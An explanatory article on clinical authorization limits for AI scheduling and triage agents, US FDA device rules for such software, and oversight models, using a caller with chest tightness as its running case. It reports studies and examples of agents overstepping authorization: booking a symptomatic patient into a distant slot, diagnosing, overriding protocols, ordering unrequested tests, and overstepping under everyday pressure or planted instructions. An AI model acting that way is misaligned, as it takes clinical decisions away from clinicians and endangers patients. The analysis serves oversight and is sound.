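# Clinical authorization limits for AI scheduling and triage agents in healthcare

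## What clinical authorization means for a scheduling or triage agent

Hospitals and clinics use AI agents to answer patients' calls, book appointments and sort patients by urgency. An AI agent is software that acts as well as converses. In a review of clinical agents, Ardic (2026) describes systems that plan towards a goal, operate other software and adjust to the results. Some of the agents' work is clerical, but some is clinical, and law or hospital policy may reserve clinical decisions for a licensed professional such as a nurse or doctor.

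Clinical authorization is permission to perform a specific clinical act on a specific group of patients. It comes from licensing law, product regulation and the hospital together. An agent that performs a clinical act without this permission exceeds its authorization, even if the patient is unharmed.

A scheduling agent talks with a patient and books, moves or cancels appointments itself. A triage agent collects symptoms and decides or proposes how urgently the patient needs care and where. This result is called a disposition, such as "call an ambulance", "see a doctor within 24 hours" or "care for yourself at home".

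Agents already answer the phone in both settings. Kayser (2026) reported in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* that healthcare agents from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), can now handle entire incoming calls on their own. AWS told Kayser that the agents give no clinical advice and pass urgent concerns to staff. Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina is putting a voice agent on the nurse triage line at all eight of its locations. Hughes (2026) reported in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that a pilot cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds.

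A 58-year-old man might call his clinic, mention that his chest has felt tight since the morning, and ask for the next routine appointment, which is twelve days away. He has asked only for an appointment, not for medical advice, but chest tightness can come from a strained muscle or a heart attack.

### From the first words to a slot or a disposition

AWS's *Announcing agentic AI for healthcare patient engagement in Amazon Connect (Preview)* describes a typical scheduling call. The software confirms the caller's identity and detects that he wants an appointment. The scheduling agent then finds a clinician from his care team, checks his insurance and asks which days and times suit him. It offers currently open slots, books the one he picks and sends a confirmation. In this sequence, the agent does not ask why he wants to come in. If he mentions a symptom, a separate safeguard for medical concerns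 should transfer the call to clinical staff.

*Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (Hasan, Salman and colleagues, 2026) describes such a safeguard in CareConnect, an experimental scheduling agent. CareConnect first checks every message against fixed word patterns in English and Arabic. If a message matches a pattern for an emergency, the agent replies with a preset instruction to seek emergency help. If it matches one for medical advice or diagnosis, the agent refuses the request. Only messages that match neither reach the language model, which interprets ordinary language and writes replies. The model can call eight tools, including tools to search for slots and to book, move or cancel appointments. The software validates each tool call before carrying it out.

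CareConnect handled 144 of 150 synthetic safety scenarios correctly. Hasan and colleagues trace most of the system's failures across all 680 test scenarios to conflicting constraints, long conversations and ambiguous dates, but they don't report separate causes for the six safety failures, which matter most for a caller like this one. Fixed patterns also catch only the phrasings someone has listed, and a list that includes "chest pain" may not include "a bit tight across the front."

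Telephone triage is much older than AI. Haimi and Wheeler (2024), in *Safety in Teletriage by Nurses and Physicians*, describe it as the entry point to clinical care, carried out in calls of two to ten minutes without seeing the patient. Nurses usually work with software that supplies the questions. *Clinical decision support improves quality of telephone triage documentation* describes one such system at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. The nurse chose from 140 algorithms, most of which covered a single symptom, and started with the caller's most urgent symptom. The software presented a group of questions, used the answers to select the next group, and continued until it reached a disposition.

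Triage dispositions can be finely graded. Nurses on the Australian helpline in *Compliance with telephone triage advice among adults aged 45 years and older* could transfer a caller to the ambulance service, send them to an emergency department, tell them to see a doctor immediately or within 4 hours, 24 hours, 72 hours or two weeks, or advise self-care. On that scale, offering a slot twelve days away amounts to telling the caller to see a doctor within two weeks.

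Newer triage agents choose their own steps instead of following a fixed decision tree. The agent in *From Days to Minutes* (2026) assessed readings from patients under remote monitoring. It had 17 tools for retrieving patient data and chose which to use and how many steps to take. It then assigned one of four levels, from outreach within 60 minutes to no action. Clinicians can inspect every question and branch of a fixed algorithm in advance, but with an agent of this type they can approve only the guidelines it works under, because nobody knows beforehand which path it will take for a particular patient.

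### Three sources of authority

A professional licence allows its holder to perform acts that other people may not, and to delegate some of them. Under the *Joint Statement on Delegation* from the American Nurses Association and the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), a nurse can delegate a task but not clinical reasoning, nursing judgment or critical decision making. In its delegation guidelines, NCSBN calls these "practice pervasive functions". They are part of all of a nurse's work, so a nurse cannot delegate them as a separate task, like taking a blood pressure reading.

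A protocol avoids part of this difficulty. It is a set of written clinical rules, approved in advance by clinicians, under which someone else may act. Clinicians use their judgment when they write the rules, and the person on the phone must follow them. England's NHS 111 telephone service relies heavily on this approach. *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services* explains that its call handlers are not clinicians. They follow software called NHS Pathways, which gives them questions to ask until it reaches a symptom that the answers cannot safely rule out. That symptom determines the level of care. Clinicians support the handlers and sometimes take over the call.

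An unlicensed person can properly give a disposition within a system built for it. It is less clear whether software can do the same. ANA and NCSBN hold the person who accepts a delegated task responsible for it, but software has no licence and cannot answer to a nursing board. Responsibility must therefore rest with the clinicians who approved the protocol and the institution that deployed the agent. How far the law allows this varies by jurisdiction and profession.

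The second source of authority is the product's intended use, the purpose for which its maker may sell it. According to the trade publication TechInformed, AWS's user guide for Amazon Connect Health states that the product is not a medical device and that healthcare providers keep full responsibility for coordinating patients' care. A hospital that set this scheduling agent to grade chest symptoms would be using it for a purpose AWS does not offer, even if it graded them well. In the United States, separate legal tests determine whether a software function is a device function and therefore falls under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

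A hospital's policy sets scope limits, which state what an agent may do, for whom, and when it must hand over to a human. Software settings put part of that policy into effect. In AWS's *Agent customization* guide, an administrator ticks boxes for scheduling, rescheduling, cancelling and checking insurance, and any unticked task goes to staff. Health systems can also add their own criteria for handing a call to a human, according to AWS's *Amazon Connect Health FAQs*.

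A scope limit can also be an instruction in plain English. *Agentic-AI Healthcare* (2025) includes one under which an appointment agent's role is "strictly limited" to appointment requests and its action must be "create", "update", "cancel" or "lookup". None of these actions hands the patient to a human, so another part of the system has to do that.

An agent has clinical authorization only where professional licensing rules, product regulation and the institution's own policy all permit it. A hospital cannot grant software a nurse's licence, and a product that regulators have cleared for triage still has no authority in a clinic whose policy reserves triage for nurses.

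### Why technical permission is not enough

Enabling the "schedule appointments" permission makes the agent technically able to book any verified caller into any available slot, whether the caller wants an annual check-up or reports chest tightness. Software permissions mostly sort actions by type, while clinical authorization also depends on the patient, the symptom and how long care can wait.

Least privilege, the security rule that software should have access only to what its job requires, is a partial remedy. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a handbook chapter for academic medical centres, recommends it for clinical agents and gives the example of an agent that drafts insurance requests and does not need write access to the medication list. But a scheduling agent cannot do its job without permission to book appointments, and for the man with the tight chest, the booking is the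 dangerous act.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents take actions that are possible but not authorized. They wrote each test task as a contract, A = (I, C, O), where I is the instruction, C the criteria for completing it, and O the actions that fall outside the assignment. Their test environment deliberately left the actions in O technically possible. They scored completion and overstepping separately, so an agent could finish its task and still exceed its authorization. They tested four models in 24 configurations on 286 tasks, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agent went beyond what the user had authorized in 19.2% of runs, and more reasoning effort made almost no difference.

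Healthcare was one of ten domains in that test, so the 19.2% figure is not an estimate for clinics, but the test's structure still applies well to them. For the caller, I is "book the next routine appointment" and C is a confirmed booking. O should include deciding how long a patient waits with a symptom that no clinician or protocol has assessed. An agent that books the slot twelve days out meets C and violates O with the same action.

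In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the person who gives the instruction also sets its limits, but in a clinic these are different people. A caller can tell the agent what he wants, but he cannot authorize it to decide that his chest pain can wait, so the agent can follow his request exactly and still exceed its authority.

### What the agent may do for the caller

The table sorts the agent's options for this call. An act is "clinical under protocol" only if clinicians have approved rules covering a man of his age with this symptom, the product's intended use includes applying those rules, and the hospital has allowed it. Otherwise, the act is "reserved". Local law can change how individual acts are classified.

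| What the agent could do | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm his identity and check his insurance | Clerical | The symptom has no bearing on either |
| Tell him which slots are open | Clerical | He learns what is available and nothing yet depends on it |
| Confirm the date of a follow-up visit his doctor ordered last month | Clerical | The doctor chose the date, though not with this symptom in view |
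| Recognize "chest tightness" from an approved list and transfer him to a nurse | Clinical under protocol | Clinicians chose both the words and the route |
| Read him an approved instruction to call an ambulance | Clinical under protocol | Clinicians fixed the trigger and the wording |
| Ask the approved questions and give the disposition they lead to | Clinical under protocol | The rules supply the judgment |
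| Book the slot twelve days away and leave the symptom unassessed | Reserved | The date settles how long the symptom waits |
| Tell him it is probably a strained muscle | Reserved | This is a diagnosis |
| Lower the protocol's "emergency" to "urgent" because he sounds well | Reserved | The agent replaces the rule with its own judgment |
| Order a heart tracing before the visit | Reserved | This is a clinical order |

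An agent can triage accurately and still exceed its authorization. Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than he is, and over-triage means rating him as more urgent. Haimi and Wheeler regard unnecessary referrals as likely safe but wasteful, and referrals to too low a level of care as potentially harmful. An agent that correctly attributes a patient's tightness to a strained muscle has made an unauthorized diagnosis, even though it has made no triage error.

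### Five ways of acting outside authorization

The plainest way for an agent to exceed its clinical authorization is to perform a reserved act, such as the diagnosis in the table. This takes no special access, because a sentence spoken on the phone is enough. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills for Healthcare* (2026), which classifies add-on instructions for agents, therefore rates clinical impact separately from technical risk and autonomy. Its scale has four levels, for outputs that have no part in a health decision, inform it, influence it or drive it. An agent with no tools can still drive a decision if the patient believes what it says.

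An agent can also apply a sound protocol to a patient or condition that the protocol does not cover. If the caller also mentions a cough and the agent runs the cough questions, it will reach a well-formed disposition from the wrong rules. The Mayo Clinic's nurses guarded against this by starting with the most urgent symptom, which takes some clinical knowledge to identify. An agent makes the same error when it applies rules written for otherwise healthy adults to a child or to someone undergoing chemotherapy.

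An agent can also break a scope limit by failing to escalate. Escalation means handing the patient to a human along with the information already gathered. 24x7's *New AI Voice Agent Streamlines Scheduling and Front Desk Workflows for Clinics* describes a Yosi Health product that listens for phrases such as "chest pain" and then follows a route the clinic has approved: a nurse line, an urgent visit, or advice to seek emergency care. If the agent misses the phrase and carries on with the booking, it breaks the limit even though it has said nothing false. Transferring the patient to a nurse line that nobody is staffing at that hour is hardly better.

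When an agent makes a clinical decision through a clerical one, it is harder to spot because there may be no escalation rule to break. The appointment record shows a name, a doctor and a time, all of which may be correct. Yet by booking the next routine slot, as the caller asked, the agent has given him the equivalent of a two-week disposition. As an adult, he is free to ignore his own symptoms, but he can make that choice properly only after someone with the authority to do so has told him what the tightness might mean, which nobody has done.

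In policy, the US health system for military veterans has long separated deciding how soon a patient should be seen from finding the appointment. The Veterans Health Administration's *Outpatient Scheduling Processes and Procedures* (2021) requires the provider to enter a "clinically indicated date", which the scheduler then uses to find a slot. (The department's inspector general, VA OIG (2025), notes that a related directive changed the term to "patient indicated date" in November 2024.) If the field is empty, the goal of an appointment within 30 days runs from the day the veteran asks for care, under the Veterans Health Administration's *Scheduling Directive 1230 Training Slides* (2021). That is a reasonable way to count waiting times, but it doesn't show how long a patient with chest tightness can wait. An agent working from a calendar alone has the same problem with every patient, because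 it never has a clinician's date.

The last way an agent can exceed its authority is by taking an unrequested next step. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes an agent with permission to route messages that infers a test result needs follow-up and drafts a message to the patient that no clinician requested. In the caller's case, the agent might book the visit and then add the heart tracing, or move another patient's appointment to make his earlier. Either could turn out to be a good idea, but the agent was authorized only to book the visit.

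Everyday pressures seem to lead agents to overstep more often than attacks do. In matched tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under everyday pressures and 17.6% under malicious instructions planted in their surroundings. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. This is an association, and it may partly reflect which tasks prompt agents to ask questions.

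### When a clinician looks

Sign-off is a licensed clinician's approval of a decision before it takes effect. For the caller, the agent might propose "see a doctor today", and a nurse would read what he reported and confirm or change the proposal before he heard it. Some settings require approval from a human, but not necessarily a clinician. For example, the AWS control called "AI autonomy" can stop the agent from completing a booking, so that it collects the patient's preferences and staff take the final action. If a receptionist takes that action, no clinician has approved the twelve-day wait. Clinicians may also approve a proposal without properly checking it. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes someone who clicks "approve" in under five seconds, and warns of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking.

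Supervision takes place during the call. Dutch out-of-hours clinics work this way with human staff. *Rationale and design of a cohort study evaluating triage*, which concerns callers with chest pain, describes trained nurses carrying out triage while doctors on site supervise them. With an agent, a nurse might follow several conversations on a screen and break in when one goes wrong. This is a different job from answering calls. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, compares the change to pilots' move from flying by hand to monitoring an autopilot, which at first led to missed warnings and too much trust in the machine. Kayser reports that Amazon also uses AI systems to check its Health AI assistant's conversations for unsafe replies, which may well catch errors but is not supervision by a clinician.

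In retrospective review, a clinician checks all or a sample of decisions after they have taken effect. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* accepts this only where staff can easily reverse the actions, there are too many to approve one by one, and something reliably flags unusual ones before they cause harm. Bookings seem to meet the first condition only in part, because staff can cancel an appointment but cannot undo the wait. If a caller with a tight chest is booked too late, a nurse who reviews the day's bookings at six in the evening can move his appointment only after he has waited all afternoon.

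With no review, the agent acts and no clinician checks its work unless someone complains. That is fine for giving parking directions or booking a visit whose timing a clinician has already set. The risk table in *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* requires approval of every clinical order and medication list change, requires a clinician to vouch for drafted messages to patients, and makes human review optional when an agent routes a message to a clinical queue. The table has no row for booking an appointment, so a hospital that adopts it must decide how much review each kind of booking needs. Booking an annual check-up is close to routing a message, while choosing a date that determines how long a patient with a symptom waits is closer to a clinical order.

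## When US device law covers scheduling and triage software

FDA regulates medical devices, and software counts as a device when its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease. The test applies to each function separately, so one phone agent can combine functions that FDA regulates with functions it doesn't. Congress narrowed the definition in December 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act, which added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act to exclude several kinds of software function. One exclusion covers administrative software, including appointment scheduling, and another covers some software that advises clinicians, but most triage software fits neither.

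### Booking as administrative support

Section 520(o)(1)(A) excludes software functions from the device definition if they are intended for the administrative support of a health care facility. Its examples include billing, claims, admissions and appointment schedules. The exclusion clearly covers an agent that checks a caller's insurance, finds an open slot and books it, whether the agent runs on a language model or a touch-tone menu.

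A product does not qualify for the exclusion just because its vendor calls it a scheduler. According to JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, even lower-risk software can come under FDA oversight if its labeling, claims or functionality suggest clinical decision-making or time-critical use. For example, a company that advertises that its booking agent gets the sickest patients seen first is describing a triage function.

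The exclusion for administrative software leaves a gap. If an agent books a man with a tight chest for an appointment twelve days away without asking why he wants to come in, it is probably still administrative software under device law, because nobody intended it to assess his symptom. FDA has clearer authority over a function that rates urgency badly than over one that never rates it. State licensing law and hospital policy have to set the limit for functions that don't rate urgency.

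### The four criteria for decision support

Section 520(o)(1)(E) excludes clinical decision support, meaning software that helps someone decide about a patient's care, but only if the function meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system that measures the body.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyze or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
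3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is a guidance document that explains how the agency reads these criteria. FDA issued it on January 6 and reissued it with a correction on January 29. *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), from the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, transcribes the corrected text in full. Guidance describes the agency's current thinking and is not binding, but FDA may disagree with a company that departs from it.

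The first two criteria concern the software's inputs. A phone agent that works from a caller's words usually meets them, because FDA treats symptoms as medical information. It can fail them if it also analyzes sound. FDA gives the example of software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough, or of a person reciting set sentences, which it considers a device. So an agent may use the sentence "I'm short of breath", but if it measures breathlessness from the sound of the caller's voice, it is probably analyzing a signal. Software that analyzes repeated measurements can also fail. A single blood pressure result is medical information, but hourly oxygen and heart rate measurements form a pattern, and software that analyzes them to detect deterioration is a device.

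Criterion 3 depends partly on who receives the recommendation. FDA defines a health care professional as someone licensed, registered or certified by a state or other governing body to provide care, and its list includes registered nurses and licensed practical nurses but not receptionists. An urgency rating shown only to a receptionist therefore seems to fall outside the exclusion, even if the software explains it well.

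The form of the recommendation also matters. Under FDA's reading, the software may offer information and options to inform a professional's decision, such as a ranked list of next steps, but it may not give a specific diagnostic or treatment output or directive, such as "Transfer this patient." Its maker also must not intend it to replace or direct the professional's judgment.

To meet criterion 4, FDA recommends that the software or its labeling identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. The output should also show the patient facts relevant to the recommendation and identify any missing data. These recommendations are easier to meet with a fixed decision tree than with a language model, whose written explanation may not match how it reached its answer.

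### What FDA changed in January 2026

The January guidance replaced a less detailed version dated September 28, 2022, according to the law firm Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*. The 2022 version was unpopular with developers. *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, by the insurer Medmarc, reports that Senator Bill Cassidy also criticized it, arguing that FDA had strayed from the terms of the Cures Act.

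The change most relevant to triage concerns software that gives a single answer. FDA has held since 2022 that a function giving one specific output, instead of a list of options, fails criterion 3. But where only one option is clinically appropriate and the function otherwise meets all the criteria, FDA now exercises enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to enforce device requirements against the function. The function is still legally a device, and FDA could reverse this policy in the next revision without an act of Congress.

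The agency applies the same approach to some risk scores, which in 2022 it treated as failing criterion 3. It now exercises enforcement discretion for software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from inputs such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but not if the software predicts that risk over the next 24 hours.

FDA's 2022 guidance counted support for time-critical decisions against a function under both criterion 3 and criterion 4. The new explanation counts it only under criterion 4, and the January 29 correction deleted a leftover reference that conflicted with this. Some of the worked examples still cite time pressure under "Criterion 3 or 4". The change makes little difference to software that handles emergencies, because a function has to meet all four criteria.

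Lawyers disagreed about how much had changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulatory shift. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) describes the changes as more than minor and calls it unusual that FDA made them without asking for public comment. Both views can be right. Companies that sell treatment-planning software gained a lot, but those that sell triage software gained less because the new discretion does not cover urgent decisions.

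### Why triage tends to fail criteria 3 and 4

Two of FDA's examples concern software that recommends a care pathway for patients with back pain. In the first, the patients have chronic low back pain. The software uses their history, how long the symptoms have lasted and documented findings to recommend a single pathway, such as conservative management or referral to a spine surgeon, and a professional reviews the recommendation and acts on it. FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against this function. In the second, the patients have acute back pain from trauma or another emergency and may need immediate treatment. That function is a device, and FDA intends to regulate it.

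The two functions could use the same method and the same screen. What separates them is how much time the professional has. FDA assumes that someone making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, so a function intended for a critical, time-sensitive task fails criterion 4 no matter how clearly it explains itself. The agency's reasoning rests on automation bias, which it expects to grow under time pressure. It distinguishes following wrong advice from failing to act because the software gave no prompt. (Experiments on clinician review test how often this happens.)

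FDA also treats a stroke algorithm as a device. The software uses a radiologist's reported findings and other information that a professional collected on admission to indicate whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke center. It passes the first two criteria because it does not analyze the scan itself. It fails criterion 3 or 4, even with highly trained readers, because it gives a specific, time-critical directive.

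FDA also treats software as a device if it analyzes a patient's medical information to detect a condition such as stroke or sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts a professional. The alert indicates that this patient may have the condition and that time is short, though it doesn't order treatment. The same applies to any function that uses electrocardiogram reports and cardiac enzyme results to identify patients who may be having a heart attack, which is closer to the case of the man with the tight chest.

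In the chronic back pain example, somebody has already separated the chronic patients from the acute ones, but a triage agent has to do this itself. Before the first question, nobody knows whether a caller needs an ambulance or a repeat prescription. If the agent's intended use includes finding the urgent cases, it includes time-critical decisions, even if nine out of ten callers have minor complaints. A developer could try to stay outside device regulation by restricting the agent to patients a nurse has already judged non-urgent, but that would remove most of the reason for buying it.

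Even non-urgent software can fail criterion 4 if the professional can't see how it works. One of FDA's examples is software that lists follow-up options after a routine mammogram. The decision isn't time-critical, and the developers trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. But FDA classes the software as a device because it does not adequately disclose its inputs, give enough detail about the training and validation data, or show which variables influenced the recommendation. A triage tool for routine appointments could also be classed as a device if its vendor keeps its method secret.

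### Advice given directly to patients

FDA says that software functions that support or provide recommendations to patients or caregivers meet the definition of a device, because criterion 3 of the exclusion covers only recommendations to a health care professional. The exclusion relies on a trained person to check the software's reasoning, which a patient on the phone usually cannot do. In one of the guidance's examples, an insulin calculator for people with diabetes fails criterion 3 only because its user is the patient.

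Whether a function is a device can therefore depend on who receives its output. For a patient whose rash has not changed for months, an agent might list "see a doctor this week" among several options for a nurse and give its reasons. That function may not be a device, but it is one if the agent says the same words to the patient.

However, FDA does not enforce device requirements against every such function. Its *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications*, revised in September 2022, lists functions that may be devices but pose so little risk that FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements. Two of them are symptom checkers. One uses a checklist of common signs and symptoms to list possible conditions and advise the user when to consult a health care provider. The other uses a questionnaire about signs and symptoms to recommend the type of health care facility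 that best suits the user's needs. In the January 2026 guidance, FDA says it intends to stay consistent with this policy when regulating decision support for patients.

Read literally, the description of the questionnaire covers much of what a triage agent does. The agent asks about symptoms and recommends a type of facility, such as an emergency department, an urgent care clinic or a doctor's office. A vendor could therefore argue that its agent is such a questionnaire, delivered by voice.

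The argument may not hold for every agent. FDA wrote the description before language models could hold a phone conversation, and a questionnaire normally has questions that somebody wrote in advance. The description concerns where a patient should go, while a disposition usually also tells the patient how soon. An agent that then books the visit has gone beyond recommending. In the same policy, FDA reserves its oversight for device functions that could endanger patients if they failed to work as intended, and an agent plainly could do so by telling a man with a heart attack to rest at home. The argument is therefore much stronger for a fixed questionnaire that sends people to a type of clinic and leaves them to decide than for an open-ended agent that tells callers they can wait.

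### The August 2026 discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, FDA's device center published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on generative AI, which produces text, speech or images. FDA states on its page for the paper that it is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy change, and leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses. The paper doesn't change the regulatory status of a phone agent, but it gives the clearest account so far of how FDA may come to think about one.

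It proposes to judge a function's risk on two axes: the activity the function performs and the consequence of relying on an incorrect output, from limited to severe. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the four levels of activity. The table's examples come from Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), except the phone agent examples, which apply the levels to the caller with chest tightness.

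| Activity level | Example | What a phone agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-directive | A cardiovascular risk score | Give general information about chest symptoms |
| Action-directing | A push to seek emergency care | Tell him to go to an emergency department |
| Action-taking under clinician supervision | Action that a clinician oversees | Prepare an urgent booking for a nurse to approve |
| Fully autonomous | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Decide on the urgent visit and book it alone |

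Software can rank high on one axis without posing the highest risk. According to Innolitics, FDA places advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy low on the grid and advice on whether to go to an emergency department for chest pain high on it, although both only provide information. Autonomous prescribing for confirmed strep ranks below autonomously starting an order set for clot-dissolving drugs in a stroke. A triage agent can therefore do serious harm through advice alone, before it books or orders anything.

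FDA also places outputs on a continuum from non-directive to action-directing, and adding "talk to your doctor" does not make a directive output less directive. The agency is considering whether functions for patients carry more risk than functions for professionals, since patients may be less able to judge an answer. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) draws attention to long conversations, in which a tool may begin with general information and become more directive. A caller can cause this without meaning to. The man might ask what usually causes a tight chest, then whether his sounds like a muscle problem, then whether twelve days is too long. By the third answer, an agent sold for booking and general questions is giving a disposition.

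### Testing competence, and the questions on agents

FDA is considering a premarket competency assessment for such devices, modeled on the training and licensing of clinicians. Because a conversational device can't be tested on every possible input, just as a doctor isn't tested on every possible patient, the developer would measure a set of abilities on standard tests, which FDA calls benchmarking, and then confirm performance in more realistic clinical settings. The developer would have to test the finished product as patients will use it, not just the language model inside.

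Innolitics lists ten elements for benchmarking, several of which seem to describe triage. One measures how long the device takes to escalate as a case evolves, whether it reassures people too readily, and whether it escalates too little or too much, so sending everyone to an emergency department would count as a failure. Another tests whether the device stays within its scope under adversarial prompts, emotional manipulation and long conversations, and also counts excessive refusal as a failure. An extra element for agents covers whether the device plans safely, notices errors in its tools and stops for a human before an action it can't undo.

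Clinical confirmation could take five forms:

- running the device on past patients' data;
- shadow deployment, in which the device works on live cases but its output stays out of the patients' care;
- conversations with trained actors;
- clinicians' judgments of its output on real cases;
- a prospective clinical study.

In a shadow deployment on a triage line, nurses would answer calls as usual while the agent recorded the disposition it would have given. Comparing the agent's dispositions with the nurses' takes little work and exposes no patient to the agent's errors, but it can't show how callers would have behaved if they had been talking to the agent.

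In the paper, FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, such as repeated benchmarking and clinicians' review of sampled conversations. Innolitics, which sells this kind of work and has lobbied for the idea since 2024, argues that monitoring catches failures no earlier study could predict. That is plausible for triage, where dangerous misses are rare and a small study may contain none. Patients who use the agent while the evidence accumulates bear the added risk. Lenz notes that FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. She also thinks the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

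FDA asks whether agents need additional evaluation or oversight because they take multi-step action without a human, use outside tools and leave fewer opportunities for human review, but it proposes no separate framework for them. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA's discussion paper doesn't explain which generative AI functions are devices. FDA acknowledges that some agents may not be, and Innolitics reports that outreach agents are among the possible exceptions. The most important question for a vendor whose agent both books and triages is which of its functions are devices, and the vendor still has to answer it from the statute, the January guidance and the older enforcement policy.

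Vendors have few precedents. MedTech Dive reported in the autumn that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, but Innolitics identifies one that FDA cleared on December 23, 2025. In that device, UpDoc's K253281, a language model performs a narrow function under clinician supervision. Innolitics's account is more convincing because it gives a clearance number and date. MedTech Dive may have used a narrower definition, since Innolitics describes UpDoc's product as a conversation on the outside with a fixed protocol inside. If that description is right, the language model handles the conversation and written rules determine the clinical decisions. That design would also suit a triage agent working under a protocol.

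### What commenters told FDA

FDA accepted comments until October 19, 2026, and received more than 500, which gave widely differing advice, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes in principle but finds them too vague to apply. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers and health systems, argues that the line between non-directive and action-directing is not self-evident. It accepts that a disclaimer doesn't make an output less directive, but wants FDA to specify what does, using objective criteria and worked examples from different areas of medicine. Otherwise, manufacturers could describe similar products differently, and reviewers could reach different conclusions.

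This criticism is fair, because some triage statements are hard to classify. "Chest tightness can be a sign of a heart attack" gives information, and "you should get that checked today" directs action, but "most people with that symptom would want to be seen quickly" could count as either. The Chamber also worries that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products around the categories instead of the risks. For example, a vendor might have its agent state how urgent a symptom is without recommending any action, which would leave a frightened caller worse off.

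The Chamber also asks FDA to use the section 520(o) exclusions to decide whether a function is a device before placing it on the grid. It objects to treating patient-facing functions as riskier merely because a patient uses them. It would rather FDA consider how the output leads to clinical action, including whether a person reviews it first and how qualified that person is. A tool that gathers information for a future visit would then rank as less risky than one that recommends an immediate change of medication. This reasoning is sound, but it does little to lower the risk ranking of most triage agents, because often only the caller reviews the agent's instructions before acting on them.

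Doctors' and hospitals' groups had other priorities. In a press release on generative AI, the American Medical Association, the country's largest physicians' group, called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. That is compatible with the two axes but doesn't settle where a triage call belongs on them. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups asked FDA to make the tools' makers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. Who should answer for an error is a separate dispute that also involves liability law.

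FDA has not yet turned the comments into policy. Before the deadline, a spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that the paper would inform future guidance, and in early November the agency was still planning to develop a policy, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Covington warns that developing the policy could take months or years. FDA's earlier work on AI devices began with a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance documents followed years later.

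### One phone agent, four functions

Suppose a clinic buys a single agent that books visits, asks callers about symptoms, rates their urgency and tells them what to do. A caller with a tight chest would go through all four functions in a few minutes without noticing where one ends and the next begins. The table applies the statute and FDA's examples to that call. FDA could disagree with some of the classifications, particularly for symptom intake.

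| Function | What it does on this call | Likely status now |
|---|---|---|
| Booking | Reserves an open slot | Not a device: administrative support |
| Symptom intake | Records his answers and shows them to a nurse | Probably not a device if it only records and displays them |
| Urgency rating | Marks the call "urgent" for the nurse | A device: the decision is time-critical |
| Disposition told to the patient | Tells him to go to an emergency department now | A device, though FDA might leave it unenforced as a symptom checker |

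The booking function stays administrative as long as a person or another function supplies the date. If the agent moves a patient from a slot in twelve days to one this afternoon because of what he said about his chest, it has first rated how urgent his case is. That rating isn't administrative, even if the vendor stores the result in a calendar.

Symptom intake is harder to classify. An agent that asks every caller the same questions and shows the nurse the answers is close to a paper form. Once it chooses each question based on the last answer, it has started to analyze the symptoms. Many scheduling agents also have a phrase detector as a safeguard, which transfers the call to a nurse when a caller says "chest pain." A simple detector is probably a routing tool. It somewhat resembles the sepsis alarm, but it only matches words and doesn't analyze a patient's information to detect a particular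 disease. A model that estimates the likelihood of a heart attack from the whole conversation, and then alerts the nurse, is much closer to the alarm. Regulating that model as a device could have the perverse effect of discouraging clinics from installing the better safeguard, and FDA's guidance gives no example that settles the matter.

The urgency rating would be more likely to avoid regulation on a call from a patient who has had the same back pain for two years. If the agent showed a nurse several options with the reasons for each, the function might meet all four criteria. If it showed only one option, and only one was appropriate, FDA's enforcement discretion might apply. A vendor can't claim either result for the whole product, because the same function also rates calls about chest symptoms.

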